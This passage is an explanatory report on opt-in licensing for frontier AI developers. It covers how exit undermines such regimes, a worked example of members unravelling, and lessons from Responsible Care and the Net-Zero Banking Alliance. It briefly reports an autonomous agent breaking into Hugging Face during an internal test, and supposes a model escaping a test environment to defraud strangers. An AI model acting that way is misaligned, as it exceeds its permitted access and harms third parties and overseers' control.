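# Opt-in licensing for frontier AI developers and the effect of exit

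## What an opt-in licence is and the four ways to leave one

An opt-in licence for frontier AI is a legal status that an AI developer may take up or decline. A developer that takes it up accepts safety duties, such as outside audits of its models, in return for a legal benefit, usually some protection from lawsuits. A developer that declines may go on building and selling AI under the ordinary law. Frontier developers are the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

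The licensor is the body that grants the licence, checks compliance and can withdraw the licence. It may be public or private. A government body, called the authorising body, approves and supervises private licensors.

Researchers and lawmakers, mostly in the United States, have proposed opt-in licensing since 2025 as a middle course between compulsory licensing and leaving safety to the companies. Members can leave, which limits how strict the standard can be, and much of the design work deals with that limit.

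### One developer, four arrangements

Imagine Larkfield, an American company that trains one of the world's most capable models and sells access to it.

Under a mandatory licence, Larkfield may not release its model, or perhaps even train it, until the government approves. If Larkfield dislikes the terms, it can give up the product, leave the country or break the law. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require this kind of licence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. (Other people use "charter" to mean an opt-in licence.)

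A bare voluntary pledge is at the other end. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they agreed to adopt internal controls, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. A developer that makes a bare pledge gains some goodwill, but its legal position doesn't change. If it leaves, it faces brief bad press, but no licensor can take anything away from it.

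Larkfield could also seek a private certificate by paying an outside audit firm to check its procedures against a published standard such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The auditor can refuse to sign. Large customers may insist on the certificate, but no statute gives it a fixed legal effect, and no public body supervises the auditor.

An opt-in licence is voluntary, like the pledge, and involves outside checks, like the certificate, but it also has a legal consequence. California has shown how easily that consequence can be dropped. An early draft of its bill SB 813, as summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, would have let private organisations certify developers. Certified developers would have had an affirmative defence, meaning a ground for defeating a claim even if the claimant's facts are true, in suits over personal injury or property damage,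 unless they had committed intentional misconduct. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The state now gives its credential to auditors, whom developers may choose to hire. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that it was audited "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the exact meaning of that phrase as unclear. Such an audit would give Larkfield something closer to a private certificate than to a licence, though it would come from an auditor the state had vetted.

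### What the law can give in return

Most of the benefits offered concern tort liability, the legal responsibility to compensate people one has injured. In the United States this is largely state law. California's basic rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated in its analysis of SB 813, holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Suppose a customer uses Larkfield's model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital may sue Larkfield as well as the intruder, arguing that a careful developer would have blocked the request. Courts have not yet settled how far such claims can go, and a developer may pay a lot to remove that uncertainty.

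A safe harbour is a rule that shields a licensed developer from specified claims. If the hospital's claim is one of them, the court dismisses it against Larkfield. A rebuttable presumption is weaker because the case goes ahead, but the court assumes that Larkfield took reasonable care unless the hospital proves otherwise. Since a claimant in a negligence suit normally has to prove carelessness anyway, the presumption adds little unless the statute makes it hard to rebut. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes an opt-in scheme built around a safe harbour and accepts that a mere presumption might lead some companies to stay out.

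Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would have displaced, for three years, state laws on the development of AI, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. It would have left alone state laws on how people use or deploy AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Who gets the benefit matters a great deal for an opt-in regime, because if Congress displaces state law for every developer, Larkfield benefits without opting in.

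### Four forms of exit

Suppose Larkfield has held an opt-in licence for two years and wants to leave it. It can do so in four ways, and the regulator loses something different in each case.

Leaving the regime means giving up the licence while continuing to do business in the same country. Larkfield no longer has the licence's duties or its safe harbour. The licensor can no longer audit the company, see its internal tests or use its main threat, which was to withdraw the licence. The courts and the legislature keep whatever power they had before, because the company, its staff and its customers are still in the country. How much protection the public loses depends on what the ordinary law requires of a developer without a licence. A developer that never joined is in much the same position, except that the licensor never saw its files.

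Switching means moving from one licensor to another within the same regime. The number of members does not change, so the authorising body may see nothing wrong. But the old licensor's knowledge of Larkfield's systems is now of little use, and the new licensor has to learn about them from the beginning. The option to switch also weakens a licensor's position before anybody moves, because when it wants an expensive test, Larkfield can mention that a competing licensor does not require it.

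Market withdrawal means ceasing to offer some or all products in a jurisdiction, even if that is only a single model. The regulator loses the leverage it had from controlling access to local customers, and residents lose the product. Residents may still be at risk, because someone abroad can use the model against them. If Larkfield's laboratories remain in the country, the regulator keeps its authority over what happens inside them.

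Relocation means moving the company, its staff or its computing to another jurisdiction. The original regulator may still set conditions on sales, but it can no longer inspect the work on site. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides AI development into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and argues that rules on deployment alone miss earlier dangers, such as the theft of a model from a badly secured computing cluster. A breach in July 2026 supports this argument. An autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A regulator with power only over sales would have had no basis for acting on an internal test of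 an unreleased model.

Market exit takes two forms, market withdrawal and relocation, and both cost far more than handing back a licence. A developer that objects to an optional duty can return the licence and stay where it is. A threat of market exit therefore makes sense mainly against a mandatory floor, meaning duties that bind every frontier developer with or without a licence. It could also make sense where the licence brings benefits so large that no company can compete without them, but then the licence is effectively mandatory.

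### From mandatory licensing to opt-in designs, and partway back

The opt-in idea grew out of proposals for compulsory licensing. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that called for licensing advanced AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed a licence for deploying frontier models, and potentially for developing them, among the ways to secure compliance with safety standards. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought that voluntary certification might help but would probably be insufficient without government intervention. No regime of this kind existed at the time, so they could not test that judgement.

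In January 2024, Smith pointed out a practical difficulty with compulsory licensing. The federal government lacked the machine learning expertise found in industry and universities, and a regulator would have to act very quickly. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, had already proposed a way around this in their 2023 paper on regulatory markets. Government would license private regulators, which would compete for developers on cost and efficiency. In the passage that Ball quotes, companies "must choose a regulator but they have the capacity to choose, and switch, regulators."

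The earlier design let developers switch regulators but not leave the regime. Ball's 2025 proposal changed "must choose" to "may choose", which gave developers an easy way out of the whole regime. The early drafts of SB 813 were also voluntary. At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out reading its voluntary testing framework as authority for mandatory licensing, and the September accord relied on what he called self-policing.

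By the end of 2026 the debate had moved partway back towards letting the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December, all of which would grant that power. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Another bill would oblige developers to submit models to the National Security Agency for review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline on 30 November that included government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

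None of this was law at the time, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicted an uphill battle even with Democrats taking control of Congress in January. The prospect of such law still matters to an opt-in design, because Larkfield will compare the licence with the law it expects to face in two years as well as with today's law. A compulsory approval regime would itself impose many of the duties that an opt-in licence might have added.

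### Strictness against coverage

Suppose Larkfield and four rivals all hold the licence, and the licensor adds a duty to give outside testers six weeks with every new model before release. The duty better protects the public against each company that stays, but it also costs that company six weeks against any competitor without a licence. Larkfield has many customers and fears lawsuits, so it still finds the safe harbour worth the delay. One rival has less to lose in court and hands its licence back. It drops the six-week test, along with every older duty it had been meeting without complaint.

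The central trade-off is that a stricter standard gives the public more protection from each member but gives members more reason to leave. The total protection depends on how strict the standard is, how many companies stay, and which ones leave. Because there are so few frontier developers, each exit cuts coverage sharply, and the company that finds safety duties most expensive may well be the one that has done least about safety so far. Full membership is weak evidence of success, because every company will stay in a licence with trivial duties.

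Ball sees some good in the pressure. He expects competition among private licensors to check the tendency of rules to grow more complex and costly over time, and he describes the companies' choice between the regime and ordinary tort law as a kind of market test. He has a point, particularly about rules that achieve nothing. But exit removes expensive duties whether or not they are useful, because developers make the choice and bear the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people such as the hospital's patients, who have no say in whether Larkfield stays.

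A mandatory licence also faces a trade-off between a stricter standard and keeping its members. But they can escape only by market exit or by giving up the business, so the standard can be stricter before anyone leaves. To set an equally strict standard without losing members, an opt-in regime must offer larger benefits or rely on a harsher law outside it. Economists call this requirement that a developer be at least as well off inside the regime as outside it a participation condition.

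### The order of the choices

Before writing the safety duties, a designer has to identify the few developers whose absence would make the regime pointless and work out what each of them faces without a licence. That determines how heavy a set of duties each developer would accept in return for a given benefit.

The designer has to settle the benefit together with the duties, because a legislature that grants the benefit before the standard exists has little left to bargain with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a governance proposal by OpenAI, found that the company had specified the benefit, preemption, far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the proposal depended.

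The designer then chooses who grants licences and whether members may switch licensors, since a member free to switch need only meet the most lenient standard available. The licence has to contain the rules for leaving from the first day. These may include tail obligations, which are duties that continue for a set time after a developer leaves the regime, and a company that has already decided to leave is unlikely to agree to them. Later, when considering duties for non-members, the designer needs to test threats of market exit and the terms other countries offer, because a company that relocates needs somewhere to go.

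The designer sets the mandatory floor last, after seeing which duties fail if a single developer leaves. The designer has to take those duties out of the licence and impose them on everyone. That changes what a developer faces without a licence, which was the starting point, so the designer will have to repeat the whole sequence at least once.

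## Working out who will join and who will stay

The participation condition can be written as a sum. A designer can do it separately for each company, first to predict whether the company will join and later whether it will stay:

benefit of the licence − cost of complying − business lost to unlicensed rivals ≥ 0

The payoff outside the regime is set to zero as a baseline for the other numbers, even though an unlicensed developer may earn billions. Anything that makes operating without a licence worse, such as a run of lost lawsuits, therefore counts as an increase in the benefit of having one.

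An estimate of which developers will join should count only the benefits that outsiders don't get. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. If licensing makes the public trust AI more, that trust also helps developers without a licence, so it is a weak reason to get one.

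The cost of complying includes only the work a developer would not otherwise do. A company that already runs the required tests pays little more than the audit fee, so complying tends to cost the most for companies that have done the least about safety.

The last term makes the regime fragile. The loss grows with the number of rivals outside it, so each developer's decision changes the sum for all the others.

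### How one departure can empty the regime

In the earlier example, Larkfield has four rivals, here called Ashdown, Brightwell, Calder and Westmoor. The licence is worth $45 million a year to each of the five firms. Complying costs Ashdown $10 million a year, Brightwell $20 million, Calder $30 million, Larkfield $40 million and Westmoor $50 million. Every member also loses $10 million a year in business for each rival outside the regime.

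At the start all five hold the licence, so nobody loses business to an outsider. Westmoor gets 45 from the licence and pays 50, which leaves it 5 worse off than it would be without it, so it leaves. Larkfield had been 5 ahead, but it now loses 10 to a rival outside and falls to minus 5, so it leaves too. Calder then has two rivals outside, is also at minus 5, and leaves. Brightwell follows for the same reason, and finally so does Ashdown, which has the lowest compliance costs of the five but would still be worse off as the only licence holder against four outsiders.

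| Developer | Cost of complying | Payoff with nobody outside | 1 rival outside | 2 outside | 3 outside | 4 outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | 10 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Brightwell | 20 | 25 | 15 | 5 | −5 | left |
| Calder | 30 | 15 | 5 | −5 | left | left |
| Larkfield | 40 | 5 | −5 | left | left | left |
| Westmoor | 50 | −5 | left | left | left | left |

Four of the five companies were content at the start, and were together 80 better off with the licence than without it. A shortfall of 5 at one company eliminated this gain. A licensor that looked only at the average payoff of 15 would have missed the problem.

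How many developers leave the regime depends on how much business each outsider takes from members. If a member lost only 5 to each outsider, Westmoor would still leave, but Larkfield would be at exactly zero. We assume here and below that a developer at exactly zero takes the licence, so the regime would settle at four members. If a member lost 8 to each outsider, only Ashdown and Brightwell would remain. A designer therefore needs to know how readily customers move from a licensed model to an unlicensed one. Some customers may prefer a licensed supplier, and if enough of them do, members would gain business from each outsider instead of losing it.

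The example favors the regime by assuming that Westmoor would get zero outside it. Some of the business that members lose would go to Westmoor, so keeping Westmoor in would take more than 5.

### Ways to keep Westmoor

The licensor could weaken the standard. If cutting the standard by a tenth cuts every company's costs by a tenth, Westmoor's cost falls to 45, which matches the benefit, and all five stay. The legislature could instead raise the benefit from 45 to 50, which would keep all five under the original standard. But the weaker standard reduces protection at four companies that had accepted the original one, and a larger safe harbour takes claims away from people whom AI has injured.

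The two repairs also differ on the day the regime opens, when nobody has joined. With a benefit of 50, Ashdown can join alone, because 50 minus 10 minus 40 is zero. Brightwell can then join with three rivals outside, also at zero, and the others can follow one by one. With the weaker standard and a benefit of 45, joining alone would leave Ashdown at minus 4 (45 minus 9 minus 40), so it waits, and so does everyone else. All five would keep the weaker licence if they already held it, but none will take it up unless they sign together. The legislature could let the licence take effect only when all five have signed, but that would give each of them a veto.

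Suppose instead that any developer that gives up its licence must pay an exit charge of 5. If Westmoor already holds the licence, it loses 5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. If it hasn't joined, it would lose 5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it stays out. Larkfield, facing an unlicensed rival, then stays out as well. The charge doesn't make the licence worth taking, but it can keep in a developer that joined expecting better terms than it got, for instance because the licensor later added a duty.

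The other four could also pay Westmoor to stay. They stand to lose 80 and Westmoor needs only 5, and five companies are few enough to negotiate a deal. But Westmoor can also work out what the others would lose and ask for far more than 5, and competition authorities would scrutinize such payments between rivals.

### What free exit is good for

A licence that nobody could leave would also have problems, because licensors make mistakes. They may require a test that was useful two years ago but now finds nothing. If members can leave, licensors have a reason to drop it, which is the market test Ball has in mind.

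Free exit also gives the licensor information about costs. Only Westmoor knows what a new test would cost it, and it has every reason to exaggerate. Suppose it tells the licensor that the test would raise its total cost to 60, when the licence is worth 45 to it. If the licensor adds the test and Westmoor keeps the licence, the claim was almost certainly false. Westmoor could leave to back up a false claim, but it would lose the licence. A consultation in which developers only state their costs lacks this check.

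Developers will join more readily if they can leave. Suppose Calder's rivals have all joined, and Calder thinks its own costs are equally likely to be 30 or 60. If it can leave freely, it gains 15 when costs are 30 and gives up the licence when they are 60, for an average gain of 7.5. If it can never leave, it gains 15 or loses 15, for an average of zero. With an exit charge of 5, it gains 15 or loses 5, for an average gain of 5. If high costs were somewhat more likely, Calder would sign the licence with free exit but refuse the permanent one. This matters for AI because nobody can say with much confidence what a sensible safety test will look like, or cost, in three years.

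The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of how leaving affects an organisation. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to try voice first.

Hirschman started with a case in which exit failed. The Nigerian railways performed badly even though competition from trucks ought to have forced them to improve. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that he concluded the angriest and potentially most vocal customers had switched to trucks. The railways were left with customers who put up with bad service. Looking back in a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that voice should complement exit and sometimes replace it as a way to correct organisations'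 failings.

Exit is also hard to interpret. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's ideas, notes that departures may not show precisely what members disliked, whereas voice is rich in information. Among the five developers, Larkfield had accepted the standard and left only because Westmoor did. But the licensor sees both give up their licences within a few months and may well conclude that the standard was too expensive for both. If it then spent a year trimming Larkfield's duties, it would not be addressing the reason Larkfield left, which an honest conversation with Larkfield could have revealed.

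Exit works as a warning only if a few members leave while enough others stay to give the organisation time to recover. An airline that loses one passenger in a hundred has time to find out why. With so few frontier developers, the warning comes too late for a licensor. If it has five members, the first departure removes a fifth of them, and in the example that is enough to make the regime collapse.

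Voice works better when few parties are involved. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled complaints as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers and predicted more of them in concentrated markets, where a few firms dominate. They tested the model on tweets that passengers sent to major American airlines. Unlike an airline, a licensor has only five customers, knows each of them by name and needs to keep them all, so it will listen to their complaints.

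A licensor that gives developers a say in the standard risks conceding too much to them. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an organisation's leaders can prevent a damaging departure by changing policy, and members who have a say in the policy get a share of what everybody gains when the member stays. If Westmoor has no say, the licensor can offer the smallest concession that works, a cut of a tenth, which leaves Westmoor no better off than if it had left. If Westmoor sits on the committee that writes the standard, it can hold out for a larger cut, because the other members know what would happen if it left. A say in the standard and a believable threat of exit can together weaken the standard more than either would alone. Patients whose hospital might suffer an AI-assisted break-in have no licence to hand back, so a designer who gives developers a say should also give one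 to somebody who speaks for the patients.

### Why the town analogy breaks down

The economist Charles Tiebout offered a more hopeful theory of exit. Public services such as policing have no ordinary market price, and people who hope that others will pay for them tend to understate how much they want them. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that local government can avoid this problem because people can choose where to live. A family that wants good schools moves to a town that has them and pays the higher taxes that fund them. Moving or staying thus reveals which services people want, as buying does in a market.

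In one of Tiebout's examples, lifeguards across the country win higher wages, and taxes go up in towns with beaches. Residents who don't care about the beach have a reason to move to a town without one. If enough of them go, the country employs fewer lifeguards. Tiebout saw this as the system working properly, since the people who left didn't think the lifeguards were worth the money.

Under an opt-in licence, developers pay for a safety test that mostly protects other people, whereas residents of a beach town pay for lifeguards who protect the residents themselves. If the test becomes more expensive and some developers leave, the drop in testing therefore does not show that the testing was not worth its price. We can learn something from Westmoor's departure about what the test costs Westmoor, but not about what it is worth to everyone else.

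Tiebout's argument assumed that one town's services neither helped nor harmed its neighbours, and he accepted that where such effects were large, towns might need some form of integration. His example was law enforcement, which local police can't handle alone, so the United States also has state police and the FBI. Harm from AI spreads at least as easily as crime, so by Tiebout's reasoning the duties that prevent it are poorly suited to competition between regimes.

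Some of Tiebout's other assumptions fit AI better than others. He imagined residents who knew every town's taxes and services, could move freely and lived on dividends, so that no job tied them to a place. A developer's lawyers will certainly know a licence's terms, and the company can give up a licence far more easily than it can relocate. He also assumed many towns, whereas a developer choosing between one licence and none has two options.

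Adding more regimes wouldn't rescue the argument, because there are still only five developers. Tiebout pointed out that with an unlimited number of towns, each resident might become his own municipal government, and he called that solution trite. Five licensors for five developers would come close to it, with every company under a regulator that suited it exactly. Tiebout also needed towns to have a best size, with crowded towns trying to lose residents, though he admitted that no sensible city politician would call his city too big. A licensor doesn't get crowded, so it would always like another member.

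The theory holds only in special cases even for towns, and an opt-in licence is well outside those cases. *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (1982) found that competition between communities is efficient under fairly restrictive assumptions, but that more generally it may produce the wrong number of communities and the wrong public services.

### Responsible Care: the worst polluters joined

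The American chemical industry offers unusually good evidence on who joins a voluntary safety programme. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

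The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, which set out activities for companies to carry out but not results to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided for itself by how much. Every year it assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

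King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested what the programme achieved. Large factories in the United States have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government, so they could compare members with non-members. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with those expected from a factory of its size in the same line of business. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members owned about a third of the facilities.

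Large firms, well-known firms and firms that worked mainly in chemicals were more likely to belong to the programme, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to pollute more than other firms in the same line of business, and after 1990 they improved more slowly relative to their industry. King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began and found that the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members.

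Firms that joined Responsible Care late or left early didn't significantly change their performance afterwards. Their leaving made little difference to the public because membership had required so little. King and Lenox also looked for evidence that clean companies left to avoid being associated with dirty ones, and found none.

King and Lenox's result needs some caution because the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with its own earlier record. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Still, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, corrected for firms choosing whether to join, and also found that the programme had failed to reduce pollution.

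However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, found that members had fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, an AI developer would keep fulfilling duties that protect its own secrets and systems even under a lax licence, and the licence's designer should worry more about duties that mainly protect strangers.

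The dirtiest chemical firms joined Responsible Care, whereas Westmoor, which had the highest compliance costs, was the first to leave the AI licence. The participation condition explains both. Nobody checked the chemical firms' reports, so a dirty firm could belong without spending much. It also had the most to gain, because after an accident it could cite its membership as evidence that it hadn't been careless. King and Lenox describe this as a form of insurance. An AI licence with a safe harbour would provide such insurance by law, which would be worth most to the developer most likely to be sued.

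The quality of the checks determines which companies an opt-in regime attracts. The riskiest developers will be keen to join if the checks are weak and will be the first to leave if they are strong. If the company with the worst safety record joins immediately without changing how it works, the licensor should review its audits.

Responsible Care offered no legal benefit, so it can't show how much one would have changed behaviour. It also involved far more companies than frontier AI does. King and Lenox mention a closer match in size, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, thought it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. A federal regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute passed its own assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.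 Operators therefore had good reason to fear falling out with the institute. They also barely competed, so they lost almost no business to less careful rivals, whereas the equally few frontier AI companies compete fiercely.

In a later essay, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly wrote that effective programmes rely on outside pressure to discipline members and often use third parties to check them. Responsible Care eventually made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

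### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: looser rules didn't stop the exits

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance came much closer to the unravelling in the example. The United Nations Environment Programme's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI) launched it in April 2021. Member banks agreed to set targets for cutting the emissions that their loans and investments financed, aiming to reach net zero by 2050. According to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak.

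At first the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's rules became stricter. In March 2024 members voted to extend the rules to their capital markets business, which means helping clients issue shares and bonds. UNEP FI (2024) noted that for some banks this business was the largest source of their attributable emissions.

Banks began to leave the Net Zero Banking Alliance late in 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reported that the six largest American banks had all left by the end of January 2025, and that five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks.

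The alliance responded by loosening its rules. It had 129 members when the vote on the new rules closed on 15 April 2025, according to the campaign group BankTrack's *‘Net Zero banks’ turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* (2025). About 80% of them voted, and 90% of those voted in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Green banking group softens rules in bid to stem Wall Street exodus*. Banks no longer had to align their financing with a 1.5°C limit on warming and could aim for "well below" 2°C instead. Five-year targets became a recommendation. The alliance's chair told Reuters that the new rules reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy, as Furness (2025) reported in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*.

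Banks kept leaving anyway, including major British members, according to Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. On 27 August the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). Members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

By April the alliance had lost only about one in seven members, but those that left included the biggest banks in the United States. Counting exits would be just as misleading for AI, because the effect of an exit on total risk depends on which developer leaves.

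The looser rules may have failed because they reduced the cost of complying but not the political pressure on members. Some American lawmakers were alleging that membership itself breached antitrust law, which bars companies from colluding, and a bank would have faced that accusation however weak its targets were. In the example, cutting the standard by a tenth saves the regime because Westmoor's problem is the cost of complying. If its problem were political attacks on licence-holders, the licensor could still lose Westmoor even after cutting the standard to nothing. A licensor therefore needs to find out why a member is unhappy before making concessions.

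Loosening the rules also seems to have driven away Triodos, a Dutch bank, which announced on the day of the vote that it was leaving. A careful company may value membership because the standard is known to be strict. The example held the benefit at 45 whatever the standard required, but a real licence may be worth less to its best members each time the rules are loosened.

It is less clear that banks left because other banks had left. The order of events fits that explanation, but the American banks all faced the same lawmakers and the same new president, so each could have decided to leave on its own. The spread of departures to Canada and Britain is slightly better evidence that some banks followed others, though large Canadian and British banks also do business in the United States and had reason to worry about its politics.

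The alliance was closer to a bare pledge than an opt-in licence, because members gave up no legal protection when they left. A statute could also remove some antitrust risk. Ball notes that AI companies could break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, and proposes that a government or private governance body act as intermediary. A statute offers less protection against a change of government. If a new administration treats a safety licence as a sign of disloyalty and favours unlicensed companies when it buys software, the benefit could fall from 45 to below zero even if the standard stayed the same.

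The alliance closed about nine months after its largest American members left. Its guidance is still available to any bank, and UNEP FI says these resources helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector-specific targets. If an AI licence failed, its test methods would also remain available, but developers would decide for themselves whether to run the tests.

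## Choosing what the licence gives in return

In the five-developer example, a licence was worth $45 million a year to each company. A real legislature has to provide that value through benefits it can grant: protection in court, relief from state laws, government contracts, early information and cover against antitrust suits. These benefits differ in who pays for them and in how much a developer would miss them after handing back its licence.

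### Ball's safe harbour

Ball has the most detailed proposal for protection in court. A legislature would set up a government commission to license private standard-setting bodies, which would need technical and legal credibility and independence from the AI industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could apply to any of these bodies for a certificate, and that body would then audit the developer once a year.

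In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. In the earlier hospital break-in example, the hospital could sue the intruder but not Larkfield. The protection would not apply if Larkfield had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning careless far beyond an ordinary lapse. The private body could also withdraw the protection from a developer that broke the standards, and the commission could revoke the private body's own licence.

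Ball's proposal would not protect developers from other claims. A developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of its models, such as when a model escapes from a test environment and defrauds strangers. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes would also survive. If a legislature wanted the standards to cover algorithmic bias, Ball would have it add protection from civil rights claims, so that developers' legal protection matched their duties.

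Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse by others, and that limit matters more now than it did in 2025. The safe harbour would not have shielded OpenAI from a lawsuit over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in began in OpenAI's own internal test. It is less clear whether the safe harbour would apply if an AI agent did damage while carrying out a customer's innocent request, since the customer would not have misused anything. If harm comes less from malicious users and more from agents acting in ways nobody asked for, the safe harbour will cover a smaller share of a developer's legal risk.

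Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so Ball doubts a court could say which misuses a developer should have foreseen. He also expects claimants to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese agent product that ran partly on Anthropic's models. If a business used Manus and harmed somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had to do with the harm.

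Ball acknowledges that many of these protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, which supports his idea of trading protection for duties. But a phone company can't decline the duties, whereas an AI developer could give up both the duties and the protection whenever the trade no longer benefited it.

Ball also allows weaker versions. The safe harbour could stop at a ceiling, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the ceiling, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage, because there would be no lawsuit to establish it. Alternatively, the presumption could replace the safe harbour and apply to all tort claims.

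### What protection in court is worth

Calder, one of the five developers, spends $30 million a year complying with the licence. Suppose that without a licence it has a 1% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that costs it $2 billion. Its expected loss is $20 million a year, so full protection is worth $20 million a year. Even with full protection, the licence leaves Calder $10 million a year worse off, before counting any business it loses to unlicensed rivals. A presumption that halves its chance of losing is worth only $10 million a year.

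| Protection | Yearly value to Calder | Value minus $30 million of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbour | $20 million | −$10 million |
| Presumption that halves the chance of losing | $10 million | −$20 million |
| Safe harbour up to $500 million of damage, presumption above | $10 million | −$20 million |
| Safe harbour up to $500 million of damage, nothing above | $0 | −$30 million |
| Full safe harbour in a state whose law governs a tenth of the risk | $2 million | −$28 million |

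The versions with a ceiling do badly because the damages in the one lawsuit Calder fears would be well above it. A ceiling keeps a remedy for the victims of a catastrophe, but it removes the protection a developer may want most. The last row shows the difficulty for a single state. California can limit claims under its own law, but a person injured in Texas may be able to sue under Texas law. Ball would prefer a federal statute, which could set one rule for the whole country.

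The sum leaves out legal fees. A safe harbour would save most of them, and a presumption would save fewer. Calder might also pay more than $20 million to remove a small chance of ruin, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. But a developer with only $500 million in assets can't lose $2 billion, so its expected loss is at most $5 million a year. The safe harbour is therefore worth little to a thinly financed company, even though the people it harms are the least likely to be paid in full.

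Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure, and the right figure will change with court decisions. One large verdict against a developer could make the licence attractive to all five companies. If judges dismissed a series of such claims, the safe harbour would lose most of its value and members might leave, even though the licensor had done nothing wrong.

How much a developer loses by leaving depends on whether the law ties protection to the date of the injury or the date of the model's release. The early versions of SB 813 protected a developer if its model was certified at the time of the injury. Under that rule, a developer that gave up its certificates would lose protection against future injuries from every model people were still using, including models it had released while certified. It would therefore lose more by leaving as its models spread. If protection depended on the release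 date, the developer could leave and keep its protection for all its old models.

### Who pays for the safe harbour

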